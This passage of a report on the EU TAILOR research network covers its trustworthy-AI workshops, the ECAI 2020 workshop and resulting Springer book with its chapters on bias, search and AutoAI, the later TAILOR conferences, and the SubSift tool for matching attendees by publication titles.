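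People who attend a workshop on trustworthy AI usually know the existing work on it and may mostly agree with it. Some of the public sector findings seem to reflect this. Human intervention, transparency and accountability were all among the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines, and the experts said that those requirements were still valid and mainly needed clearer definitions.

The choice of speakers probably made this worse. Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI opened the manufacturing workshop by arguing that deep learning was not enough and that factories needed hybrid systems, a view close to TAILOR's own thesis. At the trusted AI workshop, a Commission official was scheduled to explain the direction of EU policy shortly before the first breakouts. The Commission was one of the main intended readers of the results, so it would have learned little if participants recommended what the official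 had just described.

The organisers had some protection against this. Their form for suggesting topics let people outside the committee influence the agenda, although only people who already followed these projects were likely to see it. They also brought in many people from industry, who made up 43 per cent of participants at the manufacturing workshop. Only three of the 77 participants belonged to neither academia nor industry, so trade unions, regulators and customers had little or no representation.

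The more useful findings tended to come from people with a particular problem. At the mobility workshop, one of TAILOR's industrial partners raised the question of how to explain the output of AI that works on time series such as sensor readings, which the experts found complex and relatively new. Participants also discussed whether a self-driving car should be allowed to break traffic rules in an emergency. Allowing this would make certification much harder, because an inspector could no longer simply test the car against the rules. The general guidelines of 2019 do not settle such questions. If this pattern holds, organisers should give fewer sessions to broad themes and ask companies to bring a problem they have failed to solve.

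Organisers could also easily measure what the discussion adds by asking participants to list the five research problems they consider most important, once before the opening talks and again at the end of the day. Problems that appear only on the later lists came from the talks or the discussion. If the two lists were nearly identical, the organisers could in theory have collected the same answers by email. But TAILOR's failed questionnaire suggests that many people would not have replied, so a workshop may be worth holding just to get answers from busy people.

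## From the ECAI 2020 workshop to the TAILOR conferences

TAILOR held its first scientific meeting, the workshop at ECAI, on 4 and 5 September 2020, the week the project began. The organisers wanted researchers in learning, optimisation and reasoning to present their work to each other, and industry was not the main audience.

### The call for papers

The organisers wrote the first call for papers before the grant had started. It scheduled the TAILOR meeting for 29 and 30 August in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, although one line still gave dates in June. TAILOR's *2nd Call for Papers* gives dates in September and a submission deadline of 4 June. The pandemic then forced the whole meeting online.

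Researchers could submit four kinds of work:

- a copy of a paper that a journal or major conference had recently published or accepted
- a long paper on new material, of up to 16 pages
- an extended abstract on preliminary ideas, of up to 6 pages
- a position statement on the workshop's topic, of up to 6 pages

The first option suited a meeting between separate fields. Researchers usually save their strongest results for bigger venues, so a workshop that accepts only new papers may miss them. With this option, a specialist in automated reasoning could present a finished paper, without writing anything extra, to machine learning researchers who would not otherwise have come across it.

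At least two people reviewed each submission. TAILOR lists 35 programme committee members, based in Australia, Canada and the United States as well as Europe. At two reviews each, the 49 submissions required 98 reviews, just under three per member if the committee did them all. The second call's timetable allowed 19 days for reviewing.

### Two days online

The programme had eight slots of 90 minutes. Heintz introduced TAILOR in the first, CLAIRE held an event in the second, and the last was for the network's plans. The other five were for papers, each on a theme matching one of TAILOR's five research programmes: trustworthy AI, social contexts, acting, paradigms (ways of combining learning, optimisation and reasoning) and AutoAI. The project's leaders chaired most of the sessions, including Holger Hoos, who chaired the one on AutoAI.

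CLAIRE's *AI Researchers convened at ECAI TAILOR workshop* confirms that speakers gave 36 talks. That works out to an average of twelve and a half minutes each, including questions. The 22 long talks must have had more time than the 14 short ones. If the long talks took 15 minutes, the short ones would have taken between eight and nine.

Sessions ran one at a time, so a participant could hear every talk, which was impossible at the theme development workshops with their parallel groups. But the timetable left almost no room for conversation. People rarely use a 15-minute break online to talk to a speaker, the way they might over coffee at an in-person conference.

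### From submission to book

Heintz, Milano and O'Sullivan (2021) edited the resulting book, *Trustworthy AI*, which Springer published in April 2021 as volume 12641 of its series Lecture Notes in Computer Science. It is a post-proceedings, meaning that authors revise their papers after the meeting and the editors select from them. Two quite different acceptance rates follow:

| What was accepted | Accepted | Submitted | Rate |
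|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the workshop | 36 | 49 | 73% |
| Papers in the book | 23 | 52 | 44% |

The first rate is roughly an author's chance of giving a talk, and the second is the chance of having a chapter in the book. At least 13 of the 36 talks did not become chapters. Some of these probably presented papers already published elsewhere, which Springer would have had little reason to print again. The 44 per cent therefore makes the selection look stricter than it was, because it counts authors who never wanted a chapter as rejections. If ten of the 52 submissions were already published, the rate among the rest would be 23 out of 42, or 55 per cent.

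It is unclear why the book's submission count is three higher than the one in the workshop slides. Either late submissions or a different way of counting withdrawn papers would explain the difference.

The timing of the selection is also a little puzzling. The second call asked for final versions by 23 July, six weeks before the workshop, which is early for papers that authors were supposed to revise afterwards. The German research centre Perspicuous Computing's *Paper Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions at TAILOR 2020* (2021) announced the acceptance of one position paper on 1 February 2021, five months after the workshop. Either the centre announced the acceptance late or the editors made a second selection over the winter. The second explanation fits the book's subtitle, "Revised Selected Papers".

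### The five parts of the book

The publisher's description lists 11 full papers, six short papers and six position papers. The page numbers in the *TAILOR 2020* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, agree with this. Eleven chapters are 11 to 22 pages long, and the other twelve are six to eight.

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 8 | 88 | Data protection law, bias, explanations, certification |
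| Paradigms | 3 | 27 | Assignment problems, learning under constraints |
| Acting and Optimizing | 5 | 64 | Safe learning, self-driving cars, readable policies |
| Social | 4 | 38 | Human values, election manipulation |
| AutoAI | 3 | 47 | Learning from partly labelled data, medical images |

The part on integrating the three methods, TAILOR's central idea, takes up only a tenth of the pages. That share somewhat understates the interest in integration. A chapter under Acting and Optimizing, for instance, turns the behaviour of a trained system into rules. Authors could also have presented their best work on integration as papers published elsewhere, which the book would not include. Even so, three chapters is few for a workshop whose call was all about integration.

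Eight of the 23 chapters have an organiser or committee member among their authors, including one each from the editors Heintz and Milano. This is common at a new workshop, but it makes the book weak evidence that TAILOR reached people outside its existing contacts.

#### When a careful model is an unfair one

In the part on trustworthy AI, Cunningham and Delany (2020) ask in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* how much bias comes from the learning algorithm itself. A model can add bias that its training data does not contain, although people usually blame the data, since a model that learns from unfair decisions will repeat them. In what Cunningham and Delany call underestimation, a model predicts an infrequent outcome for a minority group even less often than it actually occurs.

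Suppose 30 of 200 loan applicants from a minority group would repay a loan. A model that predicts repayment for 18 of them underestimates the group by 40 per cent. If it predicts 30, it does not underestimate the group, although the records may still reflect years of unfair treatment.

Cunningham and Delany examine how regularisation, a standard precaution against overfitting, can cause this underestimation. Overfitting happens when a very flexible model memorises chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases. Regularisation prevents this by penalising complicated models. A simpler model keeps the broad patterns and drops the rare ones, and an infrequent outcome in a small group is among the rarest. Cunningham and Delany show that models which fit their data too loosely can underestimate such outcomes, and conclude that measures against overfitting can make bias worse.

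This is a problem for anyone working from a list of requirements for trustworthy AI. Regularisation helps a model work reliably on new cases, which is part of robustness, but it can also make the model less fair. A laboratory that works only on robustness or only on fairness might not notice this conflict.

*Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) extends work on the same problem by identifying four factors that contribute to underestimation. One is irreducible error, the part of the outcome that depends on things missing from the data. When it is high, at around 25 per cent, only fairly simple models work well on new cases, and simple models underfit. In the paper's experiments, underestimation rose with irreducible error. If this is right, collecting more records of the same kind will not solve the problem, because they will lack the same information.

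This second paper came out in the same month as Springer's book. Cunningham and Delany's paper had been online since May 2020, so researchers could build on it before the book came out.

#### Learning where to search

The part on paradigms includes a direct attempt to combine two of TAILOR's three methods. Fredrik Präntare, Heintz and three colleagues wrote *Towards Utilitarian Combinatorial Assignment with Deep Neural Networks and Heuristic Algorithms* (2021) about dividing indivisible items among recipients to maximize the total value. The value of a bundle need not equal the sum of its items' values, since a left shoe and a right shoe, for example, are worth more to one person than split between two.

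The number of possibilities grows very quickly. The delivery company with ten orders and two vans had 1,024 ways to load them, but with twenty orders and five vans it would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A program can't check them all, so it builds a plan step by step and uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how promising each partial plan is, to decide which ones to pursue. People normally design heuristics by hand, but Präntare and colleagues train a neural network to make the estimate, hoping that the search will find better plans sooner.

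This division of labour makes the results easier to trust, because the network only guides the search while the search algorithm enforces the problem's rules. A poor estimate can lead to a worse plan or a slower search, but not to an invalid plan, such as one that puts the same order in two vans. The paper describes this as preliminary work that lays the first theoretical and experimental foundations for the approach.

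#### Acting, living with others, and AutoAI

A survey of safe learning methods by Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez opens the part on acting and optimising. Most learning systems improve by trial and error, which is unsuitable when an error can break a machine or injure someone. A common remedy is to start from settings known to be safe and try new ones only when a model predicts, with high confidence, that they will be safe too.

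The social part begins with Montes and Sierra, who apply game theory's idea of an equilibrium to human values. An equilibrium is a situation where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Montes and Sierra are interested in how well the behaviour of a whole group of agents fits a given value, which you can't tell by inspecting one agent at a time.

Under AutoAI, van Engelen and Hoos work on automated machine learning for data in which only some examples have labels. In medicine, for example, there may be many scans but too little time for doctors to label them all.

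The book's last chapter is also about automated machine learning. Its first author is Mohammadreza Amirian, the doctoral student whose stay in Lausanne was the Connectivity Fund's first project a year later. It is rare for the same person to appear in the records of two of TAILOR's tools. It is unknown whether Amirian heard about the fund through the workshop.

### The conferences after 2020

TAILOR then held a series of numbered conferences.

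| Conference | Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2021 | Online | Unknown |
| Second | 13–14 September 2022 | Prague | Roman Barták, Charles University |
| Third | Between the second and fourth, probably 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fourth | June 2024 | Lisbon | Unknown |

The date of the first conference comes from LSTS, a research group on law and technology in Brussels, whose notice of a talk there is dated 20 September 2021. The conference must have been online, because CORDIS records that the project arranged no physical meetings before March 2022. The speaker was the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, on the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Hildebrandt planned to argue that the seven requirements for trustworthy AI will become real only once they are legal obligations, and that many of them call for "legal protection by design", which means developers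 would have to build protection against risks to safety, health and fundamental rights into the system itself. The choice of speaker was useful for an audience that mostly proves theorems and trains models, since the law would determine which of their methods companies had to use.

Ten days earlier, TAILOR's team at Bristol had tried a looser format. TAILOR's *New Ways of Working* (2021) describes a two-hour workshop on tools that make research easier, such as OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments. The organisers kept the last 45 minutes for discussion and for anyone who wanted to show a tool of their own, with no slides needed. This was a much larger share of the programme than the 2020 workshop had set aside.

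*2nd TAILOR Conference*, a notice from the Czech research institute CIIRC, called the Prague meeting the network's "first real opportunity" to meet in person. By then, the project was two years into a planned three. The conference was to cover trustworthy AI, the network's projects and its plans. The notice welcomed all partners and network members but didn't mention anyone else.

Hardly anything is known about the third conference, whose existence is implied by the next one being the fourth. The fourth, "Trustworthy AI from Lab to market", took place in Lisbon less than three months before the grant ended. *Presentation at Trustworthy AI conference* (2024), from the Greek research group IMU, describes a talk in which Mattheos Fikardos presented a system of several AI agents, all based on large language models, that help developers meet the AI Act's requirements at every stage of development.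 Two other EU projects had funded the work, so the conference reached at least somewhat beyond TAILOR's own research.

Another presenter, nicofirst1 (2024, *Poster Presentation at TAILOR*), showed a poster on the mental health of AI researchers. Money from the Connectivity Fund had made this initiative possible within CLAIRE's network for younger researchers. The fund's other known awards paid for research visits, so its board seems to have interpreted the rules more broadly at least once.

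*TAILOR Conference Lisbon '24* gives a participant's view, though ChatGPT transcribed the handwritten notes and garbled some of them. The notes mention talks by Wendy Ju, on robots and good manners, and by Carles Sierra, who compared the governance of AI with farming communities that share water. The participant found the breakout rooms and assigned teams uncomfortable. Assigning teams does stop people from spending two days with colleagues they already know. The notes also include a remark, apparently from a discussion about bringing research to market, that companies don't care about research and academia doesn't care about the product.

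No attendance figures have turned up for any of these conferences, and none of them seems to have led to a book. dblp's index page for the series, *International Workshop on Trustworthy AI*, has only the 2020 volume. This leaves little to judge the later conferences by, since a book would let anyone count the chapters, look up the authors and check whether people from different laboratories went on to write together. Dropping the proceedings may well have been sensible, though, because editing them takes months and researchers can publish elsewhere.

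### Matching attendees with SubSift

TAILOR's 150 laboratories had too many people for anyone to know them all, so the network also used a tool called SubSift at its events to suggest who should meet. SubSift, short for "submission sifting", began as a way to match papers submitted to a 2009 data mining conference with suitable reviewers (Price, Flach and Spiegler, *SubSift*, 2010). Flach later helped to lead TAILOR, where the Bristol group applied the same method to finding collaborators.

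As the Intelligent Systems Laboratory explains it, the method compares words:

1. SubSift collects the titles of each researcher's publications from dblp.
2. It counts the words in those titles, and in the text to be matched, and ignores their order.
3. It gives rare words more weight, using a formula called TF-IDF. In a common version, the weight is the word's count multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of researchers and *n* is how many of them use the word.
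4. It treats each set of weights as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Someone at a conference of 100 researchers searches for "fairness learning". Of the 100, 80 have used "learning" in their titles, ten have used "fairness" and ten have used "planning". Ana has used "learning" five times, "fairness" three times and "planning" four times. Ben has used "learning" ten times and "planning" three times, but never "fairness". On raw counts, Ana scores 0.80 and Ben 0.68, so Ben looks like a decent match. With the weights, calculated using base-10 logarithms, Ana scores 0.60 and Ben 0.03. Ben's score drops so far because the only search term he matches is "learning", which most of the researchers use.

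According to the Intelligent Systems Laboratory, SubSift's developers report that they applied it "successfully" at two TAILOR events, but they give no figures for how many of the people it matched talked, got on or worked together later. Matching half the attendees at random and asking everyone about these outcomes a year later would have given some idea of whether SubSift's matches were better than chance.

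*A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) provides better evidence on the general method. It tests how well various programs can tell which of two papers is more relevant to a reviewer. They got 12 to 30 per cent of the easy cases wrong and 36 to 43 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. TF-IDF did as well as the best specialised program, but only when it could use the full text of papers. SubSift had only titles for its profiles of researchers, so it probably did worse, particularly for doctoral students with two or three publications. A poor match matters less at a conference, where it wastes ten minutes, than in peer review, where it can get a paper rejected.

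A more basic problem is that SubSift matches people by similarity, while TAILOR wanted to connect fields that had grown apart and used different words. Two people with very similar publication titles probably belong to the same community and may well have met already. Someone who trains neural networks to plan routes and someone who proves theorems about scheduling could help each other a lot and still score close to zero. Organisers who want to bridge fields could instead suggest people with middling scores, or ask attendees what help they need and match their answers with other people's publications.

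TAILOR's public demonstrator allowed the second approach, but its first version covered only representatives of TAILOR's partners, so it could not help a TAILOR researcher who wanted to visit a laboratory outside the network. In their review *Computational Support for Academic Peer Review*, Price and Flach describe finding experts in an "open world", beyond any fixed list, as a key task for such tools.

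The second version let users upload their own data, which partly solves this for anyone willing to compile a list of outside researchers. It also explained each match with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a score fairly among its contributing factors. In September 2023 the European Commission's Innovation Radar, which highlights promising results from EU projects, featured SubSift. The tool was still "in an exploratory phase", according to the Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *European Commision's Innovation Radar* (2023), and its developers hoped to build it into the AI-on-Demand platform, where it could search the whole catalogue.
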